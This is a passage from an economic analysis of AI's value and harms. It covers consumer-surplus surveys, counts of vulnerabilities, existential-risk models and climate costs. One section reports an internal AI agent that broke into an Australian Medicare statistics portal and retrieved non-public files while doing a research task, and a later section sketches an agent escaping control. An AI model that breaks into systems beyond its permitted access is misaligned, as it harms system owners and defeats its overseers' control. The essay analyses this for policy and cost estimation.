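| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

For comparison, the paper cites an estimate that these tools earned $14.2 billion in consumer revenue worldwide in 2025. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's page tracking the same measure, puts consumer surplus at $183 billion in July 2026.

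The average depends heavily on a few enthusiasts. In March 2026 the median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month. (The paper gives the 2025 median as both $3.39 and $2.27.) But 12% of people refused even $500, and the calculation counts them at $500. If each of them needed $1,000, the average would rise by $60 and the national total by about $83 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore think their total may be too low. The survey question was also hypothetical, but any bias from that probably affected both surveys and so matters less for the change between them.

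The survey compares having AI with having no AI, which is a bigger problem for judging an upgrade. Of the $56 billion rise between the two surveys, about $31 billion comes from existing users valuing AI more, $20 billion from new users, and $5 billion from the interaction of the two. Better models may explain much of the $31 billion, but people also had eight more months to learn what chatbots are good for.

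Nguyen found that the average value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, while the total rose because the number of users grew. Models improved over those months, but the lower average is weak evidence of a peak because late adopters probably value AI less. If 100 users value it at $125 a month and ten newcomers value it at $50, the average drops to $118 although nobody is worse off. A more direct survey would ask the same people how much they would want to be paid to go back to last year's model for a month. If capability had passed a true peak, people would be willing to pay to go back.

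*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses people's web browsing to estimate the value of ChatGPT. It approximates the benefit as the proportional improvement in an activity, times the amount of the activity a household would have done anyway, times the value to the household of a little more of it. If AI makes someone 10% more productive at five hours of online chores a week, and an hour is worth $20 to them, the benefit is about $10 a week. The approximation works best for small improvements, so it suits a single upgrade better than the arrival of AI itself.

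Neither method covers effects on other people. A worker might demand $200 to give up AI only because colleagues still have it, but would happily give it up if everyone else did too. In that case, adding up individual answers overstates what AI is worth to the group. Faster scientific discovery would have the opposite effect, because the total would leave out its benefits to other people.

### Why counts of harm mislead

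Software flaws are among the best-documented harms connected with AI, because researchers record each one in a public catalogue under a CVE number. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new records in 2026 by November 13. Another tracker had counted 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of what the company is seeing to people using AI to search for flaws.

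The number of recorded flaws has therefore more than doubled, but most of the newly recorded ones were already in the software. Whether finding them is good or bad depends on who finds them first and how quickly others fix them.

Take a program with 100 flaws. Suppose attackers and defenders search independently, and attackers can exploit a flaw only if defenders haven't fixed it:

| | Found by defenders | Fixed | Found by attackers | Exploited |
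|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 20 | 20 | 4 | 3.2 |
| With AI, every known flaw fixed | 80 | 80 | 10 | 2.0 |
| With AI, half of known flaws fixed | 80 | 40 | 10 | 6.0 |

In both of the lower rows, AI makes attackers two and a half times as effective, and the number of flaws defenders report quadruples. Exploitation falls in one row and nearly doubles in the other, so the number of reported flaws doesn't show whether exploitation rose or fell.

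The share of flaws that attackers exploit looks more reassuring. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of the year, equal to 1.4% of the number recorded, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI tools. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was so far helping research into flaws more than attacks.

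But harm can rise even as the share of flaws that are exploited falls. According to VulnCheck, the number of exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, and the share fell only because records rose 45%. Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* that Google, which counts more narrowly, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Defenders also have less time to install a fix, because the average time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026 (CyberScoop, 2026).

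Cornelißen reports that the share was still about 1.4% in November. If so, about 1,400 flaws had been exploited, some 900 of them since the end of June, at more than twice the monthly pace of the first half. But the 1.4% may simply be the midyear figure. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that combines several catalogues, listed 674 exploited flaws in the first eight months, which suggests no such jump by the end of August.

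Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by recorded ones, because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers and the number of records would have grown even if nobody had found more flaws. Neither count measures damage. One exploited flaw in software that every hospital uses could easily do more damage than a hundred in obscure products.

### Pricing the Medicare portal breach

The harm from even a single, well-documented incident is hard to measure. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that public models normally have, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it found a way to make the Medicare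 server run its instructions and retrieved public and non-public files.

The direct damage was small. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, told reporters that the files held aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). An analyst who counted only stolen data and broken systems would estimate the harm at close to zero.

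The response cost far more. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records for incidents of this kind, and had notified more than 100 organisations. If the search lasts 60 days, it will cost at least $30 million. Attributing all of that to the Medicare breach would be arbitrary, and so would splitting it equally among 100 organisations, which gives $300,000 each. Some of the spending also has a benefit, because the search finds security holes that criminals could have used. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, confirmed that the hole in this case was real and worked on closing it.

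Delay made the incident worse. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by August 12 but did not email Services Australia until September 10, and the agency took another day and a half to notice the email. The government then set up a taskforce, commissioned a review, accepted its 18 recommendations, and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications "minor" and the incident "completely unacceptable", and said the implications might be more serious in other areas.

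Those two judgements are consistent if the breach matters mainly as a near miss. Suppose an agent behaving this way had a one in 1,000 chance of reaching a system where it would do $10 billion of damage. The expected cost of the near miss is then $10 million. If the chance is one in 100,000, the expected cost is $100,000. Uncertainty about this guessed probability affects the estimate far more than anything investigators learned about the actual server.

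It is also unclear how much of the harm to attribute to capability, since a weaker agent would probably have failed to break in, but the same agent with better safeguards might not have tried. A count of incidents leaves out all of this, because the AI Incident Database's *government of australia* page lists the breach as one entry, the same as a phishing campaign that sent more than 270,000 emails.

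### Rare, very large losses

The largest harms may be ones that haven't happened. Suppose an upgrade brings society $100 billion a year but adds a small annual chance, p, of a $50 trillion loss. It breaks even when

p × $50 trillion = $100 billion,

so p = 0.002, or 0.2% a year. At half that probability the upgrade is worth $50 billion a year on average, and at double it loses $100 billion a year. In either case, the most likely thing for people to see over the next ten years is a steady $100 billion a year and no disaster.

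A loss of $50 trillion is equivalent to about five million deaths, so it needn't mean extinction. This values each life at around $10 million, as US policymakers do, according to Charles Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

A few safe years say very little about whether p is above or below 0.2%. If the annual probability is p, the chance of n safe years in a row is (1 − p)^n. A safe record rules out a value of p, at the usual 95% level, only if that chance is below 5%:

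| Years without a disaster | Highest annual probability not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

Nobody will use one model for 1,500 years. Millions of users aren't millions of independent trials either, because they all depend on the same model and a disaster of this size would affect them all at once.

Starting from a prior belief doesn't solve the problem, because the answer then comes almost entirely from that belief. Suppose an analyst thinks p is equally likely to be 2% or 0.02%. After five safe years, the probability of the higher value falls from 50% to 47.5%, and the expected annual loss falls from $505 billion to $480 billion, which is still almost five times the benefit.

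A better approach is to break the disaster into steps, some of which happen often enough to measure. Perhaps an agent escapes control in 20% of years, reaches critical systems in 10% of those cases, and gets past the people trying to stop it in 10% of those. Multiplying these gives a 0.2% chance of disaster each year. Near misses like the Medicare breach help estimate the probabilities of the early steps. The probability of the last step is still mostly a guess, and if it is 30% instead of 10%, the upgrade goes from breaking even to losing $200 billion a year.

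Only the probability that the upgrade adds should count, and that is smaller if racing rivals would release an equally dangerous model anyway.

### Jones on growth and existential risk

People value an extra dollar less as they get richer, and money is worth nothing to them if they die. Break-even arithmetic leaves out both facts, but *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) includes them in a model of when to stop using AI.

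In the simple version, each year of using AI raises everyone's consumption c by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of killing everyone. If u(c) is the utility of a year with consumption c, the value of a year of life, as a multiple of annual consumption, is

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to an American and that annual consumption is about $40,000, so v(c), the ratio of the two, is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × v(c) is less than g, where δ is the annual existential risk from AI and g is the growth rate of consumption with AI. The best time to stop is therefore when v(c) = g/δ.

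With g = 10% and δ = 1%, people should keep using AI until v rises from 6 to g/δ = 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Starting consumption is 1. If γ = 1, v(c) = 6 + ln c, which reaches 10 when consumption is e⁴, or about 55 times its starting level. That takes 40 years of AI, with a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 1.57, so people should stop after 4.5 years, having accepted a 4% risk. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below the starting v of 6, so they should not use AI at all. Jones says he made up both values of δ.

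This is a peak in expected welfare. In the table, the unit is one year of today's consumption:

| Years of AI use | Expected welfare, γ = 1 | Expected welfare, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.5 | 6.17 | 6.08 |
| 10 | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| 20 | 6.55 | 5.62 |
| 40 | 6.70 | 4.68 |
| 80 | 6.29 | 3.14 |

With γ = 2, using AI for the optimal length of time raises expected welfare by only 1.4%, and using it for 40 years lowers expected welfare by 22%. But the model varies how long people use AI and holds the danger per year, δ, fixed. Arguing for a peak in capability would require knowing whether more capable systems have a higher δ, which the model doesn't address.

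A second version of the model asks how large a one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. It also allows for a "singularity", in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and for medical progress that halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The largest acceptable risks are:

| Risk aversion γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
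|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the row for γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7, however rich people become. With a discount rate of 1% on top of the 1% death rate, lifetime welfare is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325 without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 341.7 with it. Extinction is worth zero, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, welfare with AI rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Longer life adds to the years that extinction would take away, so its benefit isn't limited by the ceiling on utility from consumption.

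The 4.9% figure also depends on the assumption that growth without AI would be 2%. If it were zero, the figure would rise to 12%, because people would have less to lose.

Giving more weight to future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, giving them much more weight lowers it from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't reduce deaths, since extinction would also destroy later generations. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because those generations would live longer. I doubt many people would accept that gamble. The result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people think the chance of extinction is worse. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

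In his 2025 paper, Jones calculates that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person. In most of the cases he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk can be justified without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes based on standard cost-benefit analysis.

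### Combining growth with climate damage

Economists already have a way to put a monetary value on the physical effects of climate change. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* uses the DICE-AI model to subtract climate harm from AI's economic gains. It considers a modest future, in which AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and a transformative one that resembles a new industrial revolution. By 2100, income per person is growing at about 2.1% a year in the modest future and 4.1% in the transformative one, compared with 1.8% without AI.

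AI can reduce emissions by making other industries more efficient, and it can help people adapt to a warmer climate. The model includes both effects. Even so, the electricity and equipment that AI uses, together with the larger economy it creates, raise emissions on balance:

| | Modest AI | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions in 2100 (61.8 billion tonnes of CO₂ without AI) | 76.2 | 111.1 |
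| Extra warming by 2100 | 0.1°C | 0.8°C |
| Permanent loss of consumption from climate costs | 1.6% | 23% |
| Share of AI's gains lost, current climate policy | about one-fifth | about one-quarter |
| Share lost, warming limited to 2°C | 10.6% | 3.0% |
| Share lost, best carbon tax | 3.6% | 1.1% |

Under current policy, returns to added capability are still strongly positive, even though climate costs take a higher share of the gains from the more powerful AI. The shares imply gross gains of very roughly 8% of consumption in the modest future and 93% in the transformative one, so going from the first to the second adds about 85 percentage points of gain and 22 of climate loss.

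With a carbon tax, the more powerful AI instead loses the smaller share of its gains. In the transformative future, holding warming to 2°C also raises the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100 from 5.1% under current policy to 12.7%, because a less damaged economy gets more out of AI. The size of this external harm therefore depends at least as much on climate policy as on AI.

The calculation includes only one kind of external harm and leaves out how AI's gains are distributed. Adding cyberattacks or lost skills would require a similar formula for each, linking the level of AI to the damage in dollars. The climate formula starts from a measurable quantity, tonnes of carbon dioxide, but records of software flaws and AI incidents don't yet provide an equivalent unit.
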